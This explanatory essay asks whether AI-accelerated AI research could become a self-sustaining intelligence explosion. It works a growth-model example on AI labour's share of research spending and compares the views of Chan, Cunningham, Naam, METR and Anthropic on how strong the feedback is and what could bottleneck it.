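Research that goes 1.7 times faster thanks to AI is not yet an intelligence explosion, because the speedup may stop growing, like the income of Yudkowsky's investor who bought a single bond. For research to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed it up enough to produce the next improvement sooner, even if the company stops adding chips and people.

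Cunningham and colleagues applied that test in 2026 and concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it was getting stronger. A hypothetical example in Jones's model shows how both can be true. Suppose that β, which measures how much harder later ideas are to find, is 0.5, close to the value implied by the language-model estimate of r if researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Suppose also that doubling the quality of AI helps research as much as running four times as many copies of it. Finally, assume that a 1% increase in AI labour raises research output by a percentage equal to AI labour's share of research spending, as in many economic models.

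Suppose chips and staff stay fixed. If running AI workers takes 10% of research spending, doubling their quality multiplies research output by 4^0.1, a gain of about 15%, so the elasticity is 0.2. The exponent a in the growth equation is then (1 − 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.7, and progress slows down. If the share rises to 40%, the elasticity is 0.8, the exponent is 1.3 and progress accelerates. At a share of 25%, the exponent is 1 and the rate of progress stays constant. The difficulty of finding ideas is the same in all three cases, so a rising share could turn slowing progress into accelerating progress within a few years, even if diminishing returns don't ease.

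Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion. If strength means the elasticity in this example, a company with a loop that weak would be spending between 2.5% and 5% of its research budget on running AI workers. It could close the gap by shifting its spending, without a scientific breakthrough. The exponent would rise more slowly if AI workers were mostly doing tasks that were no longer bottlenecks, because the extra spending would then buy less research than the example assumes.

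Chan and colleagues concluded that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion once AI does all of the research, because the central estimates of r for AI research are above 1. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They acknowledged that the evidence was limited and the models stylised. Economists have tested those models on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available.

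Chan and colleagues treat diminishing returns as one of several things that could slow the loop, and are less sure about some of the others. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this method, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether it works better. Fields such as biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

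Tasks that AI cannot do may also limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes this obstacle, but they say researchers have no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold as of 2026, but add that newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam thinks it is still a long way off. Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will learn the parts of research that people still do. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation within a few years, and think full automation in that time should be taken seriously. One of their reasons is an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which reaches projects of several months by mid-2028, though METR considers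 its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Anthropic also considers the possibility that the trend will stall because more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea. The company thinks this is unlikely, because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has begun to level off. It also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the work Claude does best. But the ability to choose good research questions is among the hardest to measure, so it is the most likely to be missing from Anthropic's measurements. In the company's own test of choosing next steps, Claude rarely improved on a researcher's good decision, which is some evidence that the gap in judgement was still wide in early 2026.

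METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic said in November that it would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI workers. Replacing the 10% and 40% in the example with real values requires these figures.
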